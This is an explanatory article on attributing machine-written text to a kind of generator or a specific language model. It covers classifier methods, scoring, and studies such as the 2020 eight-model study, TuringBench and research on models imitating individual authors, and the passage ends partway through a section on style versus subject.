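# Attributing machine-written text to a kind of generator or to a specific model

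## What it means to attribute a text, and how it is done

Attributing a machine-written text means trying to infer, from the text itself, what produced it. The practice grew out of authorship attribution, the much older study of who wrote an anonymous or disputed document. It goes further than detection, which only separates machine text from human text. The editor of a scientific journal may need to know what kind of tool an author used, such as whether a program translated the manuscript or invented it. Someone investigating a propaganda campaign is more likely to ask whose model wrote the posts. Identifying the kind of tool may not identify the model, or vice versa.

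A machine could have produced the sentence "The committee has put off its decision until spring because the data are unreliable" in several ways. It might have translated a Spanish press release, paraphrased an English text about a panel that delayed its ruling for lack of trustworthy figures, or made the sentence up when asked for a short news item. The wording could be identical in all three cases. Even if an investigator establishes that the sentence is a translation, dozens of systems could have translated it. Learning that a particular version of GPT produced the sentence would identify the system, but the investigator still would not know whether the committee was real.

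A text can be attributed to a *generator family* or to a *specific model*. A generator family is a class of tool that performs one task: translation, paraphrase, summarising or free generation. A specific model is one identifiable system or version, such as GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A coarser alternative to naming the specific model is to name the *model line*, which includes all versions that a company releases under one name, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

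The literature has no settled vocabulary for attribution. Researchers use "family" both for kinds of tool and for model lines, and even the second use varies. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it for GPT, Claude or Gemini. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test collection for computer code, defines a family as related models with a common architecture and training philosophy, arguing that naming individual models becomes impractical as their number grows. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, use a narrower definition in which Claude Opus is a family and its maker, Anthropic, is the level above. "Family accuracy" figures from these papers are therefore not comparable. It is safer to use "family" only for the kind of tool and "line" for a group of related models.

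Identifying the model behind a text used to reveal more about the job it had done. Rosati (2022), in *SynSciPass*, assembled 110,474 scientific passages and labelled the machine-made ones at several levels, from the type of tool down to the individual model. The sources included GPT-2 for free generation, Spinbot for paraphrase and Google Translate for translation. Each program did one job, so anyone who recognised Spinbot had also recognised a paraphrase. Rosati left out multitask models such as GPT-3 and suggested that later work should test whether different uses of one model can be told apart. A present-day chatbot can do all of these jobs, so identifying the model no longer shows which job it did.

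### The tasks

*Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024), a survey now mainly of historical interest, divides the field into four problems: attributing text to human authors, detecting machine-written text, attributing text from large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots), and attributing text that a person and an LLM wrote together.

*Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (Uchendu, Le and colleagues, 2020) sets out several forms of the third problem. The easiest to state is deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text, without naming a model. Another is deciding whether two texts have the same source. This can be useful even when there are no candidate sources. For example, fifty hotel reviews may turn out to share an origin that nobody can name. Attribution in the narrow sense means picking the source from a list of candidates.

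In a *closed set*, researchers assume that the true source is on the list of candidates. In an *open set* it may be missing, so the classifier needs a way to return "none of these". This is usually a threshold, a minimum probability that the top candidate must reach. Suppose a classifier gives a text a probability of 0.48 for Gemini, 0.30 for DeepSeek and 0.22 for Qwen. Under closed-set rules, it attributes the text to Gemini. With a threshold of 0.6, it returns "none of these" because 0.48 is too low.

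In *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested this on 928 machine-written books by five models in six languages. They left one model out of the training data at a time, then included its books in the test. They chose each method's threshold on a separate set of books and kept it fixed, since a real user would not know beforehand whether a text came from a model outside the list. A low-confidence answer counted as a miss if the book came from a known model and as a success if it came from the missing one, so a stricter threshold correctly rejects more books from the missing model but also misses more from the known ones. With more training books, one of the strongest classifiers became worse at handling books from the missing model in Italian, Chinese and English. Greco and colleagues suspect that it was overconfident and firmly assigned unfamiliar texts to models it knew.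 High closed-set accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work well in open-set use.

### The methods

In the doctoral thesis *Reverse Turing Test in the Age of Deepfake Texts*, Uchendu (2023) sorted attribution methods into stylometric, deep-learning, statistical and hybrid methods. The scheme, which draws on an earlier survey by Uchendu, Thai Le and Dongwon Lee, still fits most of the work.

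**Stylometric features with a classical classifier.** Stylometry is the measurement of writing style. The researcher first turns each text into a row of numbers, such as average sentence length, the share of punctuation marks, or how often "the" and "of" occur. The researcher then puts these features on a common scale by expressing each as a distance from its average, in standard deviations. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses fourteen such features. In its collection, machine-generated texts averaged two standard deviations higher than human texts in lexical diversity (variety of vocabulary) and one standard deviation higher in entropy (roughly, how evenly a text uses different words).

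The classifier then weighs the features. In logistic regression, which Shan and colleagues used, the probability that a text belongs to a given class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₄x₁₄))

where the x's are the scaled features and the β's are weights that the computer fits to texts of known origin. Take just two features, with invented weights of 1.5 for lexical diversity and 1.0 for entropy, and β₀ = −1.5. A text that scores 2 and 1 on them gets a sum of 2.5, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.92 that a machine wrote it. For a longer list of candidates the procedure computes one sum per candidate and takes the highest.

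The method's main attraction is that anyone can see which features carried the decision. It can also be fairly accurate. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different line. Statistics of vocabulary and grammar gave 61% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Frequencies of particular words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters gave 80%, and adding every other kind of feature in the study raised that only to 81%. Most of the usable signal in that collection was evidently in small habits of wording.

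A **fine-tuned classifier** learns its features from the training texts, so nobody has to choose them. The researcher starts with a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned a good deal about English from a large body of text, and trains it further on texts with known sources. In a typical recipe, given by Uchendu, RoBERTa converts the text into 768 numbers. During training, the program sets a random 30% of these to zero to keep the result from depending on only a few of them. A final layer turns the numbers into one score per candidate, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program compares these probabilities with the true label and slightly adjusts all the weights in the network to reduce the error. It goes through the whole training set five times.

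Fine-tuned classifiers do extremely well on texts like those in their training data, but they need many labelled texts from every candidate. They may also learn the subject or format of the training texts as much as a model's style, and it is hard to tell which. Ko and colleagues tested four of these classifiers on texts from five model families. All four were more than 99% accurate on familiar kinds of text. They were about 95% accurate on patents and question-and-answer posts, which were not in the training data and which the models wrote under a different system prompt. Performance drops more when a generator is missing from the training data than when the subject is new. When Rosati removed the texts of one generator, BLOOM, from the training data, the detector's score on BLOOM's texts fell from 96.3% to 28.0%.

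One way to attribute a text is to compare its likelihood, meaning how probable the text is, under each of several models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Suppose a text has three tokens. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.25, 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying these gives the whole text a probability of 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B, so the method attributes it to B. In practice, the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of several hundred small probabilities is too small to handle conveniently.

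Companies with closed models seldom let outsiders see these probabilities. *kNNProxy* (2026) describes a workaround, which is to build a stand-in for each candidate model from a store of texts it has generated, then compare likelihoods under the stand-ins. On a closed set of four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2), this method was right 84% of the time on average, and most of the errors were Claude texts attributed to Llama 2 or PaLM 2.

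Sniffer, the tool introduced in *Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), scores every word of a text under four open models. For each pair of models, it records the share of words that one scores lower than the other, along with two measures of correlation. Together with an overall score from each model, this makes 22 numbers, which a simple linear classifier uses to attribute the text. The method can recognise ChatGPT's texts because they produce a distinctive pattern of scores across the four open models, so it doesn't need access to ChatGPT's internals, which nobody outside OpenAI has. Li and colleagues call this tracing an "unknown" origin. The term is a little misleading, because the classifier was trained on examples of ChatGPT's writing, so this was not an open set in the sense above.

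ATLAS, the method of Ko and colleagues, combines training with likelihood. It lightly adapts one open model five times, once to the writing of each line, then compares how well the five versions predict the text. A rare word can have very different probabilities under two versions and outweigh the rest of the text, so ATLAS scores each line token by token and averages the scores. A line gets the maximum score of 1 on a token when no rival gives that token a higher probability. On familiar texts ATLAS reached 99.7%, level with the fine-tuned classifiers, while Sniffer reached 76.0%. On the patents and posts ATLAS reached 98.0%, against 95.3% for the best of those classifiers and 64.5% for Sniffer. Any advantage of likelihood seems to appear mainly when the texts change, and it depends heavily on how the likelihoods are turned into an answer.

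A page of text can be attributed much more reliably than a single sentence. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand and Duenyas (2025) proved that the rates of false positives and false negatives both shrink exponentially with text length. Their proof covers tests that compare one set of models with another, or a known model with a distinguishable unknown source.

A newer approach, which needs no special training, is to show the text to a strong chatbot and ask what wrote it. In 2024 Huang and colleagues described using LLMs for attribution as underexplored. By December 2026 Desai and colleagues had reported that Claude Fable 5.2, given a single text and no list of candidates, named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models and for 35% of texts from eight other companies' models.

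### The scores

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the simplest score, but it misleads when one label is much more common than the others. In Rosati's collection, humans wrote 90.5% of the passages, so a program that always answered "human" would be 90.5% accurate without identifying any machine-written text.

The F1 score guards against this by looking at one label at a time. Say a test contains 100 texts by model A. The classifier attributes 80 texts to A, and 60 of these really are A's. Its *precision* is 60/80, or 0.75, and its *recall* is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

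F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 for A by attributing every text to A, or by attributing only the text it is surest of. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. The program that always answers "human" would have an F1 of 0.95 for that label and 0 for generation, paraphrase and translation, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.24.

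*Mean average precision* (mAP) measures the quality of the ranking behind a classifier's yes-or-no answers. For each label, the classifier ranks the texts from most to least likely to belong. Suppose two of five texts are translations, and they rank first and third for "translation". The share of translations among the texts ranked so far is 1/1 at first place and 2/3 at third. The average precision for "translation" is the mean of these, 0.83. If two of the five texts are paraphrases and they rank second and fourth for "paraphrase", the average precision for that label is the mean of 1/2 and 2/4, or 0.50. The mAP is the mean over the two labels, 0.67. A classifier can have a good mAP and still give poor answers if its cutoff between yes and no is badly set.

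### Why fewer labels give better scores

Naming the kind of tool usually produces higher scores than naming the model. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and to see how large a part one needs a score that allows for luck. Cohen's kappa is such a score:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When every label has the same number of texts, chance is one divided by the number of labels.

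A classifier might be tested on 100 texts from each of six models in three families: two translators, two paraphrasers and two free generators. If it names the right model for 60 of each model's 100 texts, its kappa is 0.52, since chance is 1/6. If an answer instead counts as right whenever it names the right family, the new accuracy depends on how many of the 40 errors per model named the other model in the same family.

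| Errors that fell on the other model in the same family | Accuracy, six models | Kappa, six models | Accuracy, three families | Kappa, three families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 60% | 0.52 | 90% | 0.85 |
| 8 of 40 (errors spread evenly) | 60% | 0.52 | 68% | 0.52 |
| 0 of 40 | 60% | 0.52 | 60% | 0.40 |

Merging model labels into families can never lower accuracy, because every answer that named the right model also named the right family. In the middle row, the whole gain from 60% to 68% is what chance would produce with fewer labels to choose from. The classifier distinguishes families better than its model-level score suggested only if its errors fall on a model's sibling more often than they would if spread evenly. In the bottom row, they fall there less often, so it distinguishes families worse than that score suggested.

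Warrens (2010) stated the general point in the title of *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*. Evenly spread errors are a special case because they satisfy a condition under which no merger changes kappa. The statistician Schouten found this condition, which is described in *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values*.

Classifiers do tend to confuse real models with others in the same line. Modarres and colleagues obtained 81% accuracy across eight lines, a kappa of about 0.79. When they compared Llama models in pairs, where guessing is right half the time, accuracy was between 61% and 72%, a kappa of 0.23 to 0.44. Desai and colleagues scored the same set of answers at three levels. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 11% of texts, the right group within a company's range (Claude Opus, for instance) for 41%, and the right company for 60%.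 Its typical mistake was to name an older model from the same company, an answer that counts as correct when that company's models are merged into one category.

Generators in the same family need not resemble each other, as with two translators from different companies. The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Uchendu, who ran the same kinds of classifier on Rosati's collection twice, once with twelve labels for the individual sources (one of them human) and once with four (human, generator, translator and paraphraser). Macro-F1 rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for RoBERTa and from 0.83 to 0.94 for BERT. These figures aren't corrected for chance, so some of the rise may come only from having fewer labels to choose from. RoBERTa scored higher with twelve labels and BERT with four, so the better classifier for identifying a model need not be the better one for identifying a kind of tool.

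## The 2020 study that set out to name one of eight language models

In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, Uchendu and colleagues gave eight language models the same news headlines, added the human articles published under those headlines, and tried to identify which of the nine sources had produced each text. All eight models are long obsolete, and the scores are only of historical interest. The study is still useful because it reports enough detail to check what the classifiers had learned to recognise, which seems to include the length of the texts.

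### Nine sources and one set of headlines

The human texts were 1,066 recent news articles, mostly about politics and mostly from CNN, with some from the Washington Post and the New York Times. Uchendu and colleagues gave each article's title to every model and set the length to 500 words. This produced 1,066 texts per model and, with the human articles, 9,594 in all.

GPT and GPT-2 came from OpenAI. CTRL took a code specifying the kind of text to produce, and the researchers chose the code for news. GROVER had the same architecture as GPT-2, but its makers had trained it to produce political news in the format of outlets such as CNN. PPLM was a smaller GPT-2 with an added mechanism that steered its word choice towards a list of political terms. XLM came from work on classifying text across languages, and XLNet was a general-purpose model that had outperformed BERT on twenty language tasks.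 FAIR was an English model from Facebook's AI research group.

The quality of the texts varied greatly. Given a headline about Putin, Xi and the coronavirus, GPT produced what reads like a scene from a novel, in which a woman speaks "softly" to someone far from home. GPT-2 came closer to the topic with political commentary, although it was about Ebola.

### The three problems

The first problem was to decide whether two texts had the same source. Uchendu and colleagues used a Siamese network, which converts both texts into rows of numbers with the same encoder and then compares the rows. The best F1 score was 0.98 when half of the pairs shared a source, but 0.79 when only 11% did, roughly the rate among random pairs from nine equally common sources.

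Much of that drop comes from the higher proportion of pairs with different sources. The network that did best on the 11% set had scored 0.97 on the balanced one, where it wrongly matched about 4% of the pairs with different sources. The 11% set has eight such pairs for every true match, so with the same error rates the network makes eight times as many false matches for each true match, and F1 falls to about 0.84. Anyone who compares every post in a large collection with every other post will face a ratio much higher than eight to one.

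The second problem was to tell human texts from machine-written ones. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a fifth of the collection, averaged 0.97 when tested on one model at a time. When all eight models' texts were pooled, it scored 0.92 if half of the test texts were human and 0.85 if only one in nine was. A version of RoBERTa trained only on GPT-2's output, and on nothing from this collection, labelled almost everything human. In the pooled test with one human text in nine, only 11% of the texts it labelled human were human, which is no better than guessing.

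The third problem was attribution itself, which meant choosing a text's source from a closed set of nine candidates. Of the thirteen classifiers tested, a random forest using stylometric features did best, with an average F1 of 0.90. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts texts by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text has fewer than eight sentences. The features came mainly from LIWC, a program that counts words in 93 categories, and also included measures of readability and entropy. The best neural network reached 0.86, but the networks were deliberately simple, so this result is little evidence of what neural networks could do even in 2020.

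The average hides a sharp division between sources. The sentence lengths below are average words divided by average sentences.

| Source | Average words per text | Words per sentence | F1, random forest | F1, mean of 13 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 432 | 16 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| CTRL | 530 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT | 345 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 | 199 | 13 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GROVER | 357 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
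| XLM | 441 | 111 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| XLNet | 453 | 90 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| PPLM | 229 | 17 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| FAIR | 250 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The random forest made few mistakes with the five models that wrote badly. Nearly all its mistakes involved the human journalists, GPT-2, GROVER and FAIR, which all wrote something like ordinary news prose. The words "a", "an" and "the" made up 8% of the human texts and between 9% and 12% of the texts by those three models, but only 0.6% of XLM's and at most about 3% of any other model's.

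### What the classifiers had learned to recognise

Uchendu and colleagues list word count first among the most useful features, followed by articles, full stops, words per sentence, auxiliary verbs, prepositions and commas. Several of these measure the length of the text or its sentences, and they worked well because some models wrote texts or sentences of distinctive length, as the table shows. XLM and XLNet put four or five sentences into a text of about 450 words, so counting full stops is almost enough to pick them out. GPT's texts averaged 345 words with a standard deviation of only 11.

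The length of a text is a poor clue to its source outside the experiment. The researchers set the same target length for every model, but average length still ranged from 199 to 530 words, probably because of how each program handled the setting and when it stopped. A user who ran GPT-2 twice and joined the results, or an editor who cut CTRL's text by half, would remove the clue without changing the style.

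The study did not control for length, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.90 depended on it. Length cannot explain all of it, because a support vector machine (another standard classifier) that used only short sequences from the text, without word count, averaged 0.83 and identified CTRL, GPT and XLM perfectly. On the four hard sources, however, it scored between 0.65 and 0.70, while the random forest scored between 0.75 and 0.82. The average lengths of those four sources ranged from 199 words for GPT-2 to 432 for the journalists, so word count plausibly explains at least some of the random forest's advantage on them.

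The models might have drifted onto different subjects, which would let a classifier identify them by topic. To check, the researchers tested a classifier that used the top twenty topics found by an algorithm, combined with two- and three-word sequences. It averaged only 0.38, and they concluded that simple topical analysis could not solve the problem. That seems right, but guessing among nine sources would score about 0.11, so subject matter did carry some information.

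All five of the simple neural networks recognised FAIR's texts almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.99 or 1.00, whereas none of the other eight classifiers scored above 0.75. One possible explanation is a formatting quirk that survived in the networks' input but was missing from the other classifiers' features, though the study does not identify such a quirk.

### A translation team's model that did no translating

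FAIR shows why a model's origin is not enough to determine its generator family. Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*, an entry in an annual translation contest. The entry covered English–German and English–Russian both ways and ranked first in all four directions.

The translation system worked in two stages. Given a source sentence x, one model proposed up to fifty candidate translations. The system then gave each candidate y a score:

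log P(y|x) + λ₁ log P(x|y) + λ₂ log P(y)

The first term measures how likely the translation is given the source, and the second how likely the source is given the translation. The third comes from an ordinary language model and measures how plausible the translation is as English, German or Russian, regardless of the source. The λ's are weights. The team had trained the English language model on news text and used it in the contest only to help choose among translations that another model had written.

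Uchendu and colleagues had this English language model continue headlines. Its texts were freely generated, like those of the other seven models, and none of them is a translation. Someone who correctly traced one to "Facebook's translation entry" would be wrong to infer that it had a foreign-language original.

### What counts as a specific model

The differences between the eight models in the 2020 study vary in kind. GROVER and GPT-2 shared an architecture but differed in training. PPLM and GPT-2 differed in size and in the steering mechanism, and PPLM was far easier to recognise. The identity of "GPT" is also a little uncertain, because the study describes it as a medium model with 345 million parameters, while the same group's later collection lists GPT-1 at 117 million.

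Someone also chose the settings each model ran with. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) tested whether a classifier could identify such settings from the text. Starting from about 90,000 news articles, they used one model, GROVER, to generate a new set of articles under each configuration.

The settings that mattered most control sampling, the step at which a program picks the next token from the model's list of probabilities. In top-p sampling, the program keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws from that group. Suppose the five possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. With p = 0.75 the program chooses between the first two, and with p = 0.95 among the first four. Top-k sampling always keeps the k most likely tokens. Lower values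 of p or k give more predictable wording.

| What varied | Values | Best accuracy (chance 33%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 70% | 0.55 |
| Top-k | 10, 30, 50 | 64% | 0.46 |
| Tokens of the original article supplied | 10, 50, 100 | 46% | 0.19 |
| Model size | base, large, mega | 44% | 0.16 |
| Tokens of the original article supplied | 10, 20, 30 | 35% | 0.03 |

The largest GROVER has about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest, but the classifiers were much less accurate at telling the sizes apart than at telling a p of 0.75 from a p of 0.95. Classifiers that ignored word order did about as well as those that used it, so Tay and colleagues concluded that the traces are mostly in the choice of words. This fits how sampling works, since a low p excludes the rarer words.

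Each model in the 2020 study apparently ran with one fixed configuration. The label "GPT-2" therefore referred to a particular version of GPT-2 with particular sampling settings, and a classifier could learn to predict that label without separating the effects of the model from those of the settings. The results of Tay and colleagues suggest that the settings could have contributed a good deal to the signal.

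Later studies differed on which changes to a model call for a new label. *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild* (2021) treats attributing text to a fine-tuned version as a separate problem from attributing it to the underlying pretrained model. In *OpenTuringBench*, by contrast, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) kept the same label through several changes. They trained classifiers on text from Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, respectively, and counted the same labels as correct for text from versions with about 70 billion. They did the same for changes in temperature, another sampling setting, which controls how often unlikely words appear.

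Whether a classifier should use or ignore the effects of sampling settings depends on the purpose of the attribution. If the aim is to find out which company's system produced a text, the classifier should learn to ignore them. Someone trying to link two batches of spam to the same operator might find them useful, because they can reflect the operator's choices rather than the company's.

### TuringBench

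The successor to the 2020 collection, *TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021), gave different sizes of the same model separate labels. It used 10,000 human news articles and 19 machine generators from ten architectures. The generators included four sizes of GPT-2 plus a separate version of it, three sizes of GROVER, two each of XLNet and PPLM, and, for the first time, GPT-3. They also included a second FAIR model, from *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020), which again used language models to rank translations. After cleaning, 168,612 texts remained, with 20 labels. All texts from the same headline went into the same part of the data, so no headline appeared in both the training and test data.

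#### False cues in the text

Uchendu and colleagues cleaned the texts of features that made the generators easy to identify, and that a classifier would otherwise rely on. Some texts contained technical markers, such as those that show where a text ends. To reach the required length, some generators repeated one word over and over, or repeated the last letter of a word dozens of times, so that "expressed" ended in a long row of d's. A few used the word "CNN" far more than the rest. The researchers deleted the markers, the repetitions, every word of more than twenty characters, and every "CNN".

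Cleaning can also damage texts. In sample passages in *Whodunit?* (Ai, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the word "people" appears as "p le", probably because the program deleted "eop", an abbreviation for an end-of-paragraph marker, even in the middle of a word. This happened to texts from at least two generators, so it may not have helped anyone tell sources apart, but the classifiers' input differed slightly from what the models had written.

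Length remained a cue. Average lengths ranged from 101 words for the newer FAIR model to 416 for the larger XLNet. GPT-1's texts again varied little in length, averaging 317 words with a standard deviation of 13. The TuringBench paper reports that text length had no clear relation to performance for any detector except RoBERTa, but that result concerns whether longer texts are easier to classify as human-written or machine-written. A classifier could use length to recognise XLNet and still do equally well on long and short texts.

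The sources in TuringBench also differed in topic, even though they had all started from the same headlines. Ai and colleagues found that they differed more in topic than the bloggers in two collections of blog posts did, and attributed this to some models' inability to stay on the subject. One FAIR text begins with a football match between Real Sociedad and Valladolid and moves within a sentence or so to the Manchester Arena bombing.

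#### Where the confusions fell

The best classifier in the original TuringBench tests was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, with a macro-F1 of 0.81 and an accuracy of 82%, where guessing would give 5%. Random forests, which had performed best in the 2020 study, reached a macro-F1 of only 0.58 with word frequencies and 0.47 with a standard set of stylometric features. The 2020 study used different features, so the comparison is loose. Ai and colleagues later raised the accuracy slightly, to 82.5%, by training a classifier to place texts from the same source close together and texts from different sources far apart.

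The scores stuck at about 80% mostly because of how the labels were drawn, not because of a general limit on attribution at the time. La Cava, Costa and Tagarelli (2024), in *Is Contrasting All You Need?*, used a similar training method and then assigned each text to the source whose average it most resembled. With all 20 labels, F1 was 0.78. It rose to 0.99 when they kept only the largest version of each architecture, which left ten models and the human writers, and it was also 0.99 when they kept only the smallest versions. Going from 20 labels to 11 raises the chance of a correct random guess only from 5% to 9%, far too little to explain the jump. The averages for different sizes of the same model were practically identical, so the classifier had little basis for telling them apart. *GPT-who* (2023) reports a similar pattern using a measure of how evenly information is spread through a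 text, with models of the same architecture tending to get similar scores.

A classifier that identified 13 of the 20 sources perfectly but could only guess among the four sizes of GPT-2 and among the three sizes of GROVER would have an overall accuracy of roughly 75%. It would get a quarter of the GPT-2 texts and a third of the GROVER texts right, which gives (13 + 1 + 1) / 20. The best classifiers scored about 82%, so they must have done somewhat better than guessing on those seven labels. This agrees with the 44% that Tay and colleagues obtained for GROVER's three sizes, where guessing would give 33%.

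For TuringBench, then, the predicted architecture was reliable, but the predicted size usually was not. Results have since improved a great deal, and on fairer tests. In 2026, Ko and colleagues reached 99.7% accuracy on familiar texts, all between 90 and 220 words long, so length revealed little about which model wrote them. Their accuracy fell to 74.3% when both the subject and the model version were new.

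## The 2022 study in which machine text was credited to a person

Jones, Nurse and Li (2022), in *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?*, used classifiers that chose among five people and had no label for a machine, whereas the 2020 study had eight labels for models and one for all human writers. When the researchers tested the classifiers on text from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to imitate the five people, the best classifiers usually attributed the text to the person imitated.

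### A thousand versions of GPT-2

The human posts came from 100 bloggers in a public research collection and 100 Twitter users sampled at random. For each person, Jones and colleagues fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 five times, on 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 of that person's posts, producing 1,000 versions. Each version wrote 100 texts. Its only prompt was a marker for the start of a post, so only the fine-tuning steered it towards a subject. The researchers discarded duplicates, exact copies of real posts and anything under five words. The remaining generated blog posts averaged about 100 words and the tweets about 14.

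The researchers trained the classifiers on 300 real posts by each of five authors and repeated the test with 20 groups of five. On real posts held back from training, BERT had an F1 score of 0.86 for blogs. BERTweet, a relative of RoBERTa built for tweets, scored 0.80 for tweets.

An answer for an imitation counted as correct if it named the person imitated. BERT and the random forest both scored above 0.8 on blogs, and 50 posts were enough for GPT-2 to produce this result. The support vector machine scored only about 0.4, although it had almost matched the random forest on real posts. The study contains no explanation for this difference. Scores on tweets were lower.

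The random forest did better on imitations of bloggers than on the bloggers' own posts, where it scored 0.76. This is probably because GPT-2 and the classifier were trained on the same posts, so the imitations derived from the classifier's training data, while the real test posts were new to it. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the test with classifiers trained on posts that were not in GPT-2's training data.

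| Posts | Classifier | F1, real posts | F1, imitations, no shared training posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | BERT | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Blogs | Random forest | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Tweets | BERTweet | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Tweets | BERT | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Tweets | Random forest | 0.71 | 0.53 |

In these fairer figures, every classifier now did worse on the imitations than on real posts, but all of them stayed far above the 0.2 that guessing among five people would give. GPT-2 had evidently learned something about each person beyond the particular posts it was trained on, though it did so less well for Twitter users. When the researchers removed imitations that closely resembled a real post, scores on blogs hardly changed, but scores on tweets fell, especially for the random forest.

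### Why no classifier answered "a machine"

The five authors formed a closed set, so a classifier had to credit every text to one of them, even a text that had nothing to do with any of them.

The missing label explains why the text was credited to a person, but not why it was credited to the person GPT-2 was imitating. If GPT-2 had learned nothing about the people it imitated, the credit would have been spread roughly at random and the scores would have been near 0.2. The result therefore reflects both a flaw in the list of possible answers and real success at imitation. The combination is worse than either alone, because in an investigation the error would implicate a particular innocent person.

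Authorship verification avoids the forced choice because it tests whether one given person wrote a text, and the answer can be no. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite a text in the style of particular people, using collections of emails, text messages and tweets. Six verification methods mostly rejected the output as the work of the person imitated, though one of them, AdHominem, often gave no decision. Elaborate prompts did not work consistently better than a one-sentence request.

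Two of the neural methods, LUAR and STAR, rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini think vocabulary is part of the reason. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, and GPT-4o's imitations were more varied than the writing they imitated. The two methods may therefore have been detecting machine text, though they weren't designed to. When a verification method rejects a text, the result doesn't show whether the real source was another person or a program.

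Jones and colleagues fine-tuned their model, while Zeng and Nini only prompted theirs. Because the two studies differ in this way as well as in the form of the question, we cannot tell from comparing them how much of the protection comes from being able to answer "no".

### Whose style, which tool, which model

One of GPT-2's imitations can be correctly described by its style (a certain blogger's), its generator family (free generation) or its specific model (a fine-tuned GPT-2). The classifiers of Jones and colleagues could only identify whose style it was, and they were usually right. The error is to treat that answer as identifying the writer. Traditional authorship attribution seldom had to make this distinction because, except in forgeries, the style of a text was normally its writer's own.

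The three answers can vary independently. In Zeng and Nini's study, GPT-4o also imitated a person's style, but its output belongs to the paraphrase family because it was rewriting an existing text.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested both style and model on the same texts. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers who wrote very consistently, showed six models three reviews by each, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. The models date from around the start of 2026 and have since been replaced by newer ones. The researchers measured style with LUAR, which turns a text into a list of numbers meant to capture its author's habits. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the reviewer's own texts was below the cutoff that best separated pairs of human reviews by the same author from pairs by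 different authors.

By this standard, the success rates were 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and 0% for DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT 5.2. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under each of two prompts, one of which forbade copying, its 200 reviews had about 700 exact sentence matches with the examples. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 such matches when they compared one half of the reviewers' own reviews with the other half.

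They then trained a random forest to identify which of seven sources, the six models or a human, had written each review. It was right about 87% of the time, compared with roughly 14% for guessing. It correctly identified over 95% of the human reviews. It did worst on Gemini's reviews, identifying under 74% of them, and most often misclassified them as human, which is unsurprising because some of their sentences were human writing. So the models, which had been told to write like someone else and had mostly failed, remained easy to tell apart.

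Typography may account for part of that 87%. Six contractions, including "I've", "it's" and "don't", each appear twice in the list of the most useful words. This would happen if some sources used straight apostrophes and others curly ones, and the program treated the two spellings as different words. Gupta and Ishihara do not discuss this, and they call their analysis of individual words preliminary. The shape of an apostrophe can identify a source within one collection, but it is hardly a feature of writing style, and many websites and word processors change it automatically.

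### Style or subject matter

A classifier can also credit a text to someone because of its subject. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) has a formula for the problem, which in simplified form is

P(t | a) = Σ P(c | a) × P(t | c, a)

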